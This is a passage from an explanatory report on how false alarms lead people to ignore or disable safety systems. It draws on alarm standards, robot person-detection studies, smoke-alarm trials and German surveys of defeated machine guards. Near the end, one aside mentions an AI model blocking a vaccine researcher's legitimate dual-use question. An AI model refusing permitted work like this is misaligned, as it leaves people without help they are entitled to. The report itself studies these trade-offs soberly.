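Many plant alarms ask a person to act instead of tripping the process. For these, industry guidance limits the number of alarms that one operator receives. EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, grades average alarm rates during steady operation:

| Average rate per operator | EEMUA 191's assessment |
|---|---|
| More than 1 per minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
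| 1 every 2 minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
| 1 every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Fewer than 1 every 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

The guide rates fewer than 10 alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset as manageable, 20 to 100 as hard to cope with and more than 100 as definitely excessive. ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's alarm standard, uses similar figures. It rates about 150 alarms a day (6 an hour) as very likely to be acceptable and about 300 a day (12 an hour) as the most an operator can manage. It also recommends that fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods contain more than 10 alarms. Vaudrey and de Salis cite the public inquiry into the 1994 accident at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, where an operator had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes.

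These figures come mainly from industry experience and judgement about how quickly an operator can deal with an alarm, not from experiments that measured how many real hazards operators missed at each rate. ISA-18.2 calls its targets approximate and says they depend on factors such as the process and the operator's skill. The targets also count every alarm, true or false, so a control room with 140 false alarms and 10 true ones a day would meet the target of 150 even though only 7% of its alarms were correct.

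### Cameras that detect people

Factories commonly protect workers from robots with cages, light barriers or zones in which any intrusion stops the machine. These can take up a lot of space and stop the machine for harmless objects. A camera with an AI model could in principle stop a robot arm for a person and let it continue when a delivery vehicle passes. But the camera system's error rate depends on what is in front of it, so it is harder for engineers to calculate than the failure rate of a pressure transmitter, which stays roughly the same across similar plants.

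Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, show that a stopping rule's false-trip rate depends on the scene. They tested several rules using public video of pedestrians and simulated robots that stand still. The robot should stop when someone comes within half a metre. One rule uses only a person's sideways distance from the robot and ignores depth. The sideways distance is never greater than the true distance, so with exact positions the rule misses nobody. But it also stops the robot for people a safe distance in front of or behind it. Even with exact positions, it flagged 8.5% of harmless cases in one scene and 18.4% in another, where each case is one pedestrian, one robot and one video frame. Across the three scenes, only 7.5% to 20% of its stops were necessary.

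Taiwo and Ekechi explain most of this with geometry. If people are spread evenly over a scene much deeper than the stopping distance, the share of correct stops is about

π(τ + R) / (2D)

where τ is the stopping distance, R here is the robot's radius and D is the depth of the scene. With their half-metre distance and a robot of radius 0.3 metres, about 10% of stops would be correct in a scene 12 metres deep, and about 5% in one twice as deep. An engineer who measured the false-positive rate in a small test cell could therefore be badly wrong about a long warehouse aisle, even with a perfect sensor.

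A real detection model found 43% of the pedestrians in one scene and 26% in another. In the first scene, the sideways rule kept the robot stopped unnecessarily 20.6% of the time and missed 13.0% of the moments when someone was too close. A rule that also used depth reduced unnecessary stops to 1.1% of the time but missed 40.6% of those moments. The cameras filmed the pedestrians from above, a view the model handled poorly, so a detector trained for a particular factory should do better.

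Taiwo and Ekechi also calculate their uncertainty from ten-second blocks of video rather than counting each frame as a separate test, because neighbouring frames are so similar. This similarity is a more serious problem when engineers combine frames to reach a safety target.

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that watches a robot arm and stops it when a person is present. On a deliberately difficult test set of 2,520 frames containing 7,532 marked people, the system missed 1,897 of them, about 25%. The researchers' target was fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. They calculate that combining nine consecutive frames would be enough, because the miss rate of 0.2518 raised to the ninth power is about 0.000004. They note that this works only if errors in the nine frames are statistically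 independent.

That is unlikely for the failures they found. Their system had trouble with a person bending down to tie a shoe and with one mostly hidden behind a box. At ten frames a second, nine frames cover less than a second, so the person would probably still be bending down in the last one. If a tenth of the misses come from poses or clothing that defeat the model in every frame, combining more frames cannot bring the miss rate below about 2.5%. The beta factor limits redundant pressure sensors in the same way.

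Another problem is that the calculation compares a probability per group of nine frames with a limit per hour. At ten frames a second, there are 4,000 such groups in an hour. Even if errors were independent, the system would miss a person in about 0.016 groups for each hour that someone was in view. Not every miss would lead to a collision, but the nine-frame result alone does not show that the system meets the hourly limit.

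If a detection in any one of the nine frames stops the arm, the system uses one-out-of-nine voting. With a false-positive rate of 1% per frame and independent errors, about 9% of harmless nine-frame groups would trigger a stop. Requiring several frames to agree would reduce false stops but increase misses and delay the response.

A miss rate per person can also exaggerate the danger, because the test frames contained three people on average and detecting any one of them would be enough to stop the arm. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people who judged an AI detector for trains also treated some misses as worse than others. They gave by far the lowest ratings when the AI missed people on the tracks directly ahead, and they rated false alarms as less serious than misses overall. But hardly any of the false alarms involved an object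 in the train's path, so the comparison does not show how people would rate a false alarm that called for an emergency stop.

### Two detectors with the same blind spots

A second AI model helps only to the extent that it detects people the first one misses. Two models that each miss 25% of people would both miss about 6% if their errors were independent, and 25% if they missed the same people. Models trained on similar pictures are likely to fall between those figures. Kurzidem and colleagues explain that people in most training sets are walking or standing upright, so several models may all miss a person lying down or crouching. AI companies that run two classifiers in sequence face the same problem. An engineer would have to measure how often both models miss the same person, and a result from one factory might not apply in another.

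Using a different kind of sensor should reduce the overlap. Kurzidem and colleagues add conventional motion detection, which does not need to recognise a human shape, but it could miss someone standing still, and a passing delivery vehicle might set it off. *AI-Driven Safety Systems* (Di Paco, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype with a robot and a lathe that combines cameras with radio tags in workers' clothing. Darkness or a large box is less likely to interfere with a radio tag, but a visitor might not be wearing one.

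Di Paco and colleagues argue that this combination reduces both misses and false detections, because both systems would have to fail together to produce a wrong result. The voting table shows why two sensors cannot reduce both errors by simple agreement. When they disagree, the machine must either stop, which allows more false stops, or continue, which allows more misses. Reducing both requires a third source or some way to judge which sensor to trust.

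Engineers can also have the robot predict where a person could move and stop only if its path might cross that region. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) calculate these regions from camera images and the errors of earlier predictions. The regions are less than a seventh the volume of those based on standard worst-case assumptions about human speed, which should mean fewer unnecessary stops. When the camera input looks unfamiliar, the system briefly relies on its earlier predictions instead of stopping at once, which reduced interruptions by 24% in a real workspace.

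Thumm and colleagues calculate with 99.999% confidence that dangerous failures occur at most 0.00000095 times an hour, or about once in 120 years of continuous operation. This upper limit is just within the range required for many collaborative robots. But it applies only to conditions like those in their test data, in which a person spends 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. If someone worked there for 23 minutes an hour and the risk rose in proportion, the limit would be ten times higher and outside the required range. The method also assumes that exactly one person is present. Thumm and colleagues call their result necessary but not sufficient for certification.

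Engineers do not yet have a finished international standard for handling these problems. BSI, the British standards body, acknowledges that existing functional-safety standards do not fully cover AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report also known as TR 5469, describes available methods, including using conventional safety functions to protect people from AI-controlled equipment. A planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this work into requirements. In April 2026, Kurzidem and colleagues wrote that it was still under development and not yet usable. The comment period for the draft of its third part, which contains examples, closed that month. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which Di Paco and colleagues say allows AI-based safety functions, takes effect in January 2027.

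## What controlled experiments show about responding to alarms and disconnecting them

Engineers can calculate how often a shutdown system will trip falsely, but not how many false trips operators will tolerate. Experiments can help, because the researcher sets the number of false alarms and watches what people do. Laboratory experiments have mostly measured whether participants act on an alarm during a session of a few hours at most. Trials of smoke alarms in homes have recorded how many still worked months or years after installation.

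### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

Researchers split an operator's dependence on an alarm system into compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is getting on with other work while it is silent, trusting it to sound if something goes wrong. Meyer, who drew the distinction in papers from 2001 and 2004, expected false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance. The DuPont operators who ignored a true alarm had stopped complying. An operator who stops relying on the alarm system keeps checking the instruments, so the system no longer frees any attention for other work.

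*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) measured how often 138 undergraduates responded to alarms while working on a demanding hand-control task. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, a strategy known as probability matching. The rest responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

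Matching is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If 25% are true, someone who matches ignores three-quarters of the real hazards. Under the cost rule, an operator should respond to all of these alarms if a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, and to none if it is less than three times as bad.

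### One detector at five base rates

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 students in a simulated chemical plant. About six containers of product a minute passed an inspection point, where a detector showed a green light for good quality or a red one for bad. Students could send each container for rework or let it pass, while also doing mental arithmetic to order chemicals. In every group, the detector caught 80% of the bad containers and flagged 40% of the good ones. Only the share of bad containers differed between groups, ranging from about 5% to about 82%, which changed the share of alarms that were correct from 10% to 90%.

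In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was correct. They practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw a table of the detector's true record. By the second half of the session, the group whose alarms were correct 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them, while the groups with 70% and 90% correct alarms responded to almost all. Because one group ignored most alarms and another responded to nearly all of them at the same false-positive rate of 40%, any limit on what operators tolerate cannot be a single false-positive rate that applies at every base rate.

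Most individuals did not follow probability matching, although the averages looked as if they did. Of the 35 students whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 3 responded to nearly all of them, and 16 fell in between. Those in between responded somewhat more often than matching would predict, for example to 66% of alarms when 50% were correct. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students were reluctant to simply ignore an alarm and settled on a compromise.

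Students who ignored the alarms may have been responding sensibly to the scoring. They gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a miss or a false alarm, so responding to an alarm earned more points on average only if the alarm was more than 50% likely to be true. When 90% of alarms were false, ignoring them earned the most points and left more time for the arithmetic, at which these groups did better. A plant that punished lost production as heavily as missed hazards would give its operators the same incentive.

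The point at which people stop responding also varies between experiments. Manzey and colleagues saw a jump in responses as the share of correct alarms went from 50% to 70%. They also describe an experiment by Getty and colleagues (1995) in which people responded quickly when 39% or more of alarms were correct, and slowly when 25% were. The tasks and payoffs differed, so neither figure is a general limit.

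### When operators can check an alarm first

Plant staff can often check another instrument before acting. In the second experiment, 80 students could open a menu and inspect an image that always showed the container's true state. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. Being able to check almost eliminated the habit of ignoring alarms. Even when 90% of alarms were false, nobody ignored more than 90% of them, and most students checked nearly every one.

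Students whose alarms were mostly false made more correct decisions about them (98% when 10% of alarms were correct) than students whose alarms were mostly true (87% when 90% were correct), because the second group often acted without checking. Students also accepted a 10% chance of reworking a good container but checked when there was a 10% chance of letting a bad one pass, although both errors carried the same two-point penalty. Checking reduced the amount of work students did. In the three groups with the most false alarms, they placed 19% fewer orders than similar groups that had no way to check.

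When a further 60 students had to inspect two readings for each check, which took about 14 seconds, they checked only slightly less often. Adding another task had a larger effect. When another 60 students also had to open and close valves in sequence to replace coolant, those whose alarms were 90% false ignored most of them, and three of these twelve students ignored more than 90%. With 70% false alarms, checking was still the most common response. A manager who wants operators to take doubtful alarms seriously may therefore gain more by giving them fewer other tasks than by shortening each check.

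One test of how people approve an AI coding agent's commands showed dangerous commands to 1,053 people. As with the students, more people doing this task may skip the check when they have other work to finish.

A few misses can also make people rely less on an alarm system. When students could check and had only the arithmetic to do, they never checked a green light if 98% of green lights were correct, but checked about 40% of them if 93% were correct. With the extra coolant task, they checked only about 9% at the same 93% accuracy. A busy operator may trust an alarm system's silence more than an idle operator does, even though the system is no better.

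Manzey and colleagues recommend automating the response to alarms that an operator cannot check if more than half are correct, since people follow nearly all such alarms anyway. If fewer are correct and a miss would be serious, they recommend requiring operators to act on every alarm, as airline pilots usually must when they receive a collision-avoidance alert. Automation would remove the risk that someone ignores a true alarm, but if only 51% of alarms were correct, almost half of the automated responses would be false stops. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a stop.

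### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared the two kinds of error directly. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key. One group had no help, one had a perfect spoken alarm, and two had alarms that were right in 48 of the 80 trials.

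| Alarm | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 80% (32 of 40) | 0% | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 0% | 80% (32 of 40) | 0.88 s |

Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms were slower than students with no alarm and worse at telling a failure from normal operation. Students whose alarm was prone to misses performed about as well as those with no alarm, and they caught 95% of the failures the alarm missed.

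The two faulty alarms gave the same amount of information. The one prone to false alarms stayed silent in 8 trials, the one prone to misses sounded in 8 trials, and both were always right in those trials. In the other 72 trials, each left the student with nearly even odds. The difference in performance must therefore come from how people react to the two kinds of error, or from the fact that one alarm interrupted them 72 times and the other only 8.

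False alarms also seemed to reduce reliance, which Meyer's account did not predict. Before any alarm had sounded in a trial, students in the false-alarm group steered less accurately than those with the perfect alarm, presumably because they kept glancing at the gauge even though their alarm never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that a false alarm is so noticeable and annoying that people conclude the whole system is faulty, without considering which kind of error it makes.

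Manzey and colleagues found no such effect. But their groups with the most false alarms also had the most trustworthy green lights, because a low base rate produces both, so any loss of reliance would have been hard to detect. Their participants also had to open a menu to check, whereas Dixon's students could always see the gauge.

Wickens and Colcombe seem to contradict Dixon and colleagues more directly, because their student pilots did better with an alert that gave more false alarms. But the false-positive rate in the pilots' experiments rose from 29% (10 of 34 harmless aircraft) to 47% (16 of 34), while misses fell from 10 to 4 of 46 conflicts. Dixon's students faced a false-positive rate of 80%. The pilots could also benefit from responding more slowly, because two aircraft's paths become easier to judge as they approach each other. Waiting has no such benefit when a tank is about to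 overflow. So false alarms are not always worse than misses, though a very high rate of them can make an alarm worse than none.

### What the 70% figure measures

Wickens and Dixon (2007) collected 35 results from 20 studies and compared people who had an imperfect automated aid with people who did the same task unaided. The aid improved performance if its reliability was above about 70% and worsened it below that, according to Schuler's (2024) University of Michigan dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*. Reliability explained 41% of the variation between results, and other factors accounted for much of it.

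Reliability here is the share of all events that the aid classifies correctly, which combines false alarms with misses, so the 70% figure does not mean that operators tolerate a false-positive rate of 30%. If half of all events are harmful, an aid with 70% reliability could flag 60% of harmless events and miss nothing, or miss 60% of harmful events and never give a false alarm. Dixon's experiment showed that people can react very differently to two aids with the same reliability.

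The figure also depends on the high base rates in laboratories. If 1 event in 10,000 is harmful, a device that never reacts is 99.99% reliable but useless. The AI classifier with about 4,000 false stops and 90 correct ones is 99.6% reliable. A classifier that was 70% reliable would make about 300,000 errors in a million actions, nearly all of them false stops. Schuler notes that experimenters raise the base rate above real-world levels. This is practical, because at six events a minute and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a participant would see a real hazard about once every 28 hours.

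The 70% figure also compares people using an aid with people working alone, so it depends on how well people do without help. People can read a gauge unaided, but they cannot smell carbon monoxide, so a detector that makes many errors could still be much better than nothing.

Most importantly, the figure marks the point where an aid stops being useful, not the point where people reject it. Participants in such experiments can ignore an alarm but can't disconnect it. Wickens and Colcombe cite evidence that people can go on depending on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. Households that disconnect a smoke alarm, by contrast, reject an aid that could save their lives.

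Schuler avoided part of the problem in a later meta-analysis by separating responses to alarms from responses to silence. People complied with alarms more as the share of correct alarms rose (a regression coefficient of 0.74) and relied on silence more as the share of correct silences rose (0.89). If both scales run from 0 to 1, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of correct alarms goes with a rise of about seven points in compliance. People also checked more often when the automation was less accurate. They appeared more sensitive to misses than to false alarms, but the evidence for that difference was weak (p = 0.08).

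The meta-analysis is more useful to a designer than the 70% figure because it links behaviour to an alarm's predictive value. However, it measures compliance during an experiment, not how long an operator leaves the system on. An average trend can also hide a sudden drop, such as the one between 70% and 50% correct alarms in Manzey's first experiment.

Trust can also return more slowly than it disappears. Schuler describes an experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) in which an aid for classifying underwater vessels switched between 55% and 95% reliability. People whose aid improved slowly used it more, but this increase was smaller than the drop in use among people whose aid got worse. If operators react the same way, fixing an unreliable detector will not immediately restore their trust.

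Simulator experiments with students can show which conditions change people's responses, because the researcher varies one condition and assigns people to it at random. They don't reliably show how large the change would be among professionals. A student loses two points for a miss and is finished by the afternoon. A control-room operator has training, written procedures and colleagues, and a miss could kill someone, all of which should encourage a response. But the operator may also have heard the same false alarm for years, which a short experiment can't reproduce.

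### Smoke alarms that households could disconnect

Smoke alarms provide a better test of disabling, because residents can easily remove the battery and the two common types have different rates of nuisance alarms. An ionisation alarm passes a small electric current between two electrodes and sounds when smoke disrupts it. A photoelectric (or optical) alarm shines a beam of light past a sensor and sounds when smoke scatters light onto it. The ionisation type is more sensitive to the small particles that cooking produces, so it goes off more often without a fire. Researchers can give households one type or the other at random and see whether the type with more nuisance alarms is more likely to end up not working.

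In *Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality*, Mueller, Alter and colleagues (2008) compared the two types of alarm in 761 low- to middle-income households in King County, Washington. After nine months, 20% of the ionisation alarms and 5% of the photoelectric ones did not work. For both types, the most common reason was a disconnected or missing battery. After 15 months, an ionisation alarm was still 2.7 times as likely as a photoelectric one to be missing or not working. Tormey, writing for the Seattle research centre that took part in the trial, adds that residents' most common reason for disconnecting or removing a battery was nuisance alarms.

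*Ionization and photoelectric smoke alarms in rural Alaskan homes* (Fazzini, Perkins and Grossman, 2000) had earlier found a similar gap in four Inupiat villages. Homes with ionisation alarms had more than eight times the rate of false alarms of homes with photoelectric ones. After six months, households had disconnected 11 of the ionisation alarms (19%) and 2 of the photoelectric ones (4%). The study measured disconnection directly, which is more relevant here than whether an alarm works. But each village received only one type of alarm, without randomisation, and villages may differ in how people cook or heat their homes.

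The results from rural Iowa were less clear. Yang, Peek-Asa and colleagues (2008), in *Smoke Alarms by Type and Battery Life in Rural Households*, tested 1,991 alarms in 643 homes a year after installation. Residents reported false alarms from 12.3% of the ionisation alarms and 5.4% of the photoelectric ones, but 91.4% of the ionisation alarms and 93.5% of the photoelectric ones still worked, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Battery type mattered more, with 94.7% of alarms with long-life lithium batteries still working, compared with 90.1% of those with carbon-zinc batteries.

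Peek-Asa, Yang and colleagues (2010) found a clearer difference between the sensors at 42 months, when 78.2% of ionisation and 85.5% of photoelectric alarms were working (*Smoke Alarm and Battery Function 42 Months After Installation*). They also write that the nine-month check in King County found no difference between the types, which conflicts with the 20% and 5% that Mueller and colleagues report.

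Nuisance alarms may explain only part of the seven-point gap between ionisation and photoelectric alarms in Iowa. After 42 months, 69.3% of alarms with a reported nuisance still worked, compared with 83.1% of the others. Residents reported nuisances from about 11% of ionisation alarms and 6% of photoelectric ones. If five or six more ionisation alarms in every hundred were nuisance-prone, and each was about 14 percentage points less likely to work, that would account for less than one point of the gap.

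That is probably an underestimate. Yang, Jones and colleagues, in *Do nuisance alarms decrease functionality of smoke alarms near the kitchen?*, studied the alarm nearest the stove in 628 of the Iowa homes and asked about nuisance alarms in the previous 12 months. An alarm whose battery was removed in the second year could not have gone off in the fourth, so the alarms that had gone off most often may appear in the data as having had no nuisance alarms. Even so, a reported nuisance alarm roughly halved the odds that the device still worked. When the analysis accounted for nuisance alarms, the difference between the sensor types shrank by more than 15% and was no longer statistically significant.

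A large trial in London had the opposite result. For *Prevalence of working smoke alarms in local authority inner city housing*, Rowland, DiGuiseppi and colleagues (2002) installed one of five models in each of 2,145 households. Nearly half the alarms did not work after 15 months, and the odds of working were 2.24 times as high for ionisation alarms as for photoelectric ones. Two of the three ionisation models had a pause button, while neither photoelectric model did. Residents who could silence an alarm briefly might have had less reason to remove its battery. However, Rowland and colleagues single out the sensor, the battery and whether anyone in the home smoked as factors, so the button may not be the explanation.

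Interviews with residents suggest why so many alarms failed. Roberts, Curtis and colleagues (2004), in *Putting public health evidence into practice*, spoke to 58 adults from the London trial, 48 of whom had received an alarm. A third of the recipients found it very sensitive. One mother could not remember how to silence hers, and her three-year-old was screaming, so she hit it with a broom until it broke. An eight-year-old turned up the television in response to the noise. Three people took out the battery while they cooked.

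These residents thought they were at high risk of fire and would have recommended smoke alarms to others. Roberts and colleagues argue that the residents were weighing an immediate, certain harm to their wellbeing against a distant, uncertain one. If so, reminding people that fires are dangerous will do little, because they already know. An alarm that is easier to silence or goes off less often would address the reason they gave.

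### How much detection a quieter alarm can give up

The simple model of protection multiplies the detection rate by the share of time the system stays enabled. Using the King County figures, with 80% of ionisation alarms and 95% of photoelectric alarms working, the ionisation type must detect about 19% more fires to protect equally well (95 / 80 = 1.19). For example, if photoelectric alarms gave timely warning of 80% of fires, ionisation alarms would need to do so for 95%. If photoelectric alarms gave timely warning of more than about 84%, even a perfect ionisation alarm would protect less well.

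| Study | Time since installation | Ionisation alarms working | Photoelectric alarms working | Extra detection the ionisation type needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fazzini and colleagues, Alaska (share still connected) | 6 months | 81% | 96% | 19% |
| Mueller and colleagues, King County | 9 months | 80% | 95% | 19% |
| Yang and colleagues, Iowa | 12 months | 91.4% | 93.5% | 2% |
| Peek-Asa and colleagues, Iowa | 42 months | 78.2% | 85.5% | 9% |

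In London, the photoelectric type would have to make up the difference. The range is too wide for a manufacturer to safely assume 19% everywhere. The 19% figure also describes a single moment. If households in King County disconnected their alarms at a steady rate, an average of 90% of ionisation alarms and 97.5% of photoelectric alarms worked over the first nine months, and the ionisation type would have needed to detect only 8% more fires.

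People who cook often may have both more nuisance alarms and more kitchen fires. If so, the missing batteries would be concentrated in the homes that most need an alarm, and ionisation alarms would have to perform even better to make up for this.

Ionisation alarms generally react faster to flaming fires, such as burning grease on a stove, and photoelectric alarms to smouldering ones, such as a cigarette in a sofa. A laboratory test of detection alone could not settle which to buy, because protection also depends on how many alarms are still working. If all fires were flaming, and working ionisation alarms gave timely warning of 95% of them and working photoelectric alarms of 85%, ionisation alarms would still protect against fewer fires with the share of alarms working in King County (76% compared with 81%), but more with the 12-month figures from Iowa (87% compared with 79%).

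The actual difference in detection may be smaller than in this example. *Performance of Home Smoke Alarms*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports tests in which both types consistently gave people time to escape from most home fires. That makes keeping the battery in the alarm more important. Yang and colleagues suggest a photoelectric alarm near the kitchen, where nuisance alarms are most common. A household could still use an ionisation alarm elsewhere.

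Better instruction can keep alarms working without any change to the sensor. In the randomised trial reported in *Increasing smoke alarm operability through theory-based health education*, some residents practised with their alarm when the installer fitted it. Two years later, there was one extra working alarm for every three homes given this practice.

The home trials show that people will disable a safety system they believe in, and the randomised ones show that changing the device can affect how many units still work. The percentages from these trials do not apply to a refinery, where a bypass may need a signature and the next shift can see it in the log. The closest professional equivalents are devices that one person can disable unobserved, such as a guard on a workshop machine. Field records of air traffic alerts can show how trained controllers behave over longer periods, but the researchers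 do not choose which controllers receive more false alarms. A company could measure the effect on plant operators directly by randomly assigning different alarm limits to similar control rooms and counting the bypasses over several years.

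## What surveys and usage records show about how often safety systems are switched off

Some of the best evidence of professionals disabling safety systems comes from workshop machines. Their safeguards include fixed guards, such as fences, and movable guards, such as doors with an interlock (a switch that stops the machine when the door opens). They also include protective devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when something interrupts a beam. Safety specialists call disabling any of these safeguards "defeating" it. Two German surveys examined how often this happens.

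### Counting devices and counting machines

*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) collected estimates from about 1,000 safety experts in metalworking and studied about 200 machines in detail. Summaries disagree about whether its best-known figure, 37%, refers to machines or safety devices. A press release from DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, says that at least 37% of stationary industrial machines were affected by bypassing, while DGUV's project page says that about a third of safety devices were.

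The 37% figure is a share of protective devices. Respondents to the questionnaire gave the percentage of protective devices on machines that were permanently defeated and the percentage that were temporarily defeated. The average answers in DGUV's report were 14.1% and 22.7%, which add up to 36.8%. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, 2011), a later set of slides, also gives the two parts as shares of devices.

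The share of safeguards defeated can differ from the share of machines affected because a machine can have several safeguards. Suppose 100 machines have three each, and workers have defeated 111 of the 300, or 37%. The number of machines with a defeated safeguard could be anywhere from 37, if workers defeated all three on each affected machine, to 100, if they defeated at least one on every machine.

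The 37% is also an average of widely differing opinions. For permanently defeated devices, the standard deviation was 14.5 percentage points, slightly more than the average. Company safety specialists estimated that 32% of devices were defeated permanently or temporarily, while the insurers' inspectors estimated 38%. The "1,000 experts" were 940 people, and according to DGUV about 35% of them were other company staff or managers attending training courses.

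The newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, ran from 2020 to 2022 and had 839 respondents from many industries. This time the question was about machines, and respondents estimated that, on average, safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of them, 17.2% temporarily for certain tasks and 10% permanently.

The surveys counted different things in different industries, so the drop from 37% to 27% does not show that defeating became less common. In the newer survey, the estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6% of machines. However, most respondents (57.3%) believed that defeating had become less common over the previous decade, while 18.5% thought it had become more common.

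The 27.2% figure for defeated safeguards on machines in Germany is an estimate based on survey answers, not inspections. DGUV recruited respondents at trade fairs and seminars, in trade journals and on social media. People who had seen a serious case may have been keener to answer, which would push the estimate up. Almost 70% of respondents were safety professionals, and workers may hide defeated guards from them, which would push it down. A larger survey recruited in the same way would have the same problems. To measure the rate, inspectors would have to visit a random sample of workshops unannounced and check every machine.

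### What a manager's knowledge shows

Respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 33% of machines where superiors tolerated the practice, compared with 22.9% where they did not. For permanent defeats, the figures were 10.9% and 5.7%. DGUV concludes that managers have a huge influence on safety.

The DGUV survey can't show whether managers' tolerance leads to more defeated safeguards, though it may. DGUV asked whether a superior had known about a defeated safeguard, and it treats that knowledge as tolerance. But a manager is more likely to notice a defeated safeguard in a company with many of them, even if the manager's attitude has no effect on the number. The same person also estimated the number of defeated machines and what superiors knew, so a respondent with a low opinion of the company might have given unfavorable answers to both questions.

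Company size could explain part of the difference too. In companies with fewer than 50 employees, respondents estimated that 37.1% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 23.1% in companies with 250 or more. Small companies were also more likely to have a superior who knew about the defeated safeguards (59.1% compared with 45%). A small company might have older machines, or nobody whose job is to find a better way of doing the work. Comparing companies of similar size with similar machines would help separate these explanations.

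Accident figures are even harder to interpret. Among respondents whose superiors tolerated defeating safety devices, 36.8% reported an accident caused by it, compared with 17.9% of the others. The question was whether such an accident had ever happened, so these figures don't measure how often accidents occur, although DGUV calls them accident rates. Similarly, the share of AI coding users who have ever bypassed a permission prompt reveals little about a typical session.

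### Guards that get in the way

The German evidence suggests that people defeat safeguards mainly because the safeguards make work slower or impossible. From the experiments with alarms, we might have expected the main reason to be that safeguards stop machines when nobody is in danger.

In the newer survey, 63.3% of respondents said safeguards were most often defeated for troubleshooting and clearing faults, 52.1% named setup and adjustment, and 51.1% named repair. In these jobs, a worker often needs to watch a moving part closely or make small, precise movements while the machine is running. If the machine has no safe operating mode for this, the worker can either defeat the safeguard or leave the job undone.

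The types of safeguard also fit this explanation:

| Safeguard | Respondents who said it was defeated frequently or permanently |
|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as interlocked doors | 45.4% |
| Fixed guards, such as fences | 32.1% |
| Protective devices, such as light barriers | 14.9% |

More than twice as many respondents said that fixed guards were frequently or permanently defeated as said so of protective devices, even though a fixed guard such as a fence detects nothing and so can't have a false positive. A falling scrap of material can make a light barrier stop a machine, but otherwise the barrier doesn't block the worker's view or reach. These figures are shares of respondents, not of devices, so they don't show how likely a particular fence or light barrier is to be defeated. However, the earlier survey also found that people rarely defeated light curtains and laser scanners.

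Respondents to the earlier survey gave 1,605 reasons why people defeat safeguards. DGUV sorted them into categories, and saving time, pressure to perform and raising production made up 43%. Convenience accounted for 238 reasons and poor ergonomics for 177. No category covered false trips, and only 20 reasons fell under "other". False trips may still have been important, because a worker who defeated a light barrier that kept stopping the machine for no reason might have answered "to work faster", and the analysts would have counted that as saving time.

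The detailed study of 202 machines also didn't record whether the safeguards' interruptions were necessary. Inspectors rated how far each safeguard obstructed work on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very strongly). Blocking the view scored highest, at 2.6, and interrupting the work or the machine scored 1.98. Inspectors filled in the questionnaire only when they found or were told about a defeated safeguard, so the study can't show how common defeating is, or whether it is more common on machines with frequent false trips.

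Safeguards were often incompatible with the work. Workers had defeated safeguards for automatic operation on 100 of the machines, and 60 of these had no safe way to carry out the manual tasks that the work required. The same was true of 63 of the 82 machines with safeguards defeated for setup and other special modes. When a safeguard was defeated for one task, nobody restored it for automatic operation in 69% of cases, according to DGUV.

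The operators seemed to see little danger in this, unlike the London residents who disabled smoke alarms despite thinking they were at high risk of fire. On a scale from 1 to 6, the operators' average rating of the danger was 2.53, compared with 4.23 from inspectors and safety specialists. But inspectors filled in the operators' part of the questionnaire for 96 of the 202 machines, and had the operator's help with only 22 of those.

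*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* comes closer to a direct test, because its checklist of 72 possible incentives includes false alarms and trips. Five safety practitioners applied it to 37 activities on 18 machines in four companies and recorded 20 cases of a bypassed safeguard. Convenience was an incentive in 18 of these cases and the lack of a suitable operating mode in 17. False alarms and trips were not recorded as an incentive in any of them, and no one listed them as a potential incentive for bypassing the safeguards still in use. The companies had volunteered, and 20 cases are too few to rule out a cause that matters on, say, one machine in ten.

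When a worker opens a machine's door to watch a slow movement and the interlock stops the machine, it's hard to say whether the stop is a false positive. By the designer's rules the stop is correct, because a person can now reach a moving part, but the worker may see it as false. A more accurate detector would not help the worker, or a vaccine researcher whose dual-use question an AI model blocks.

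### Designing out the motive

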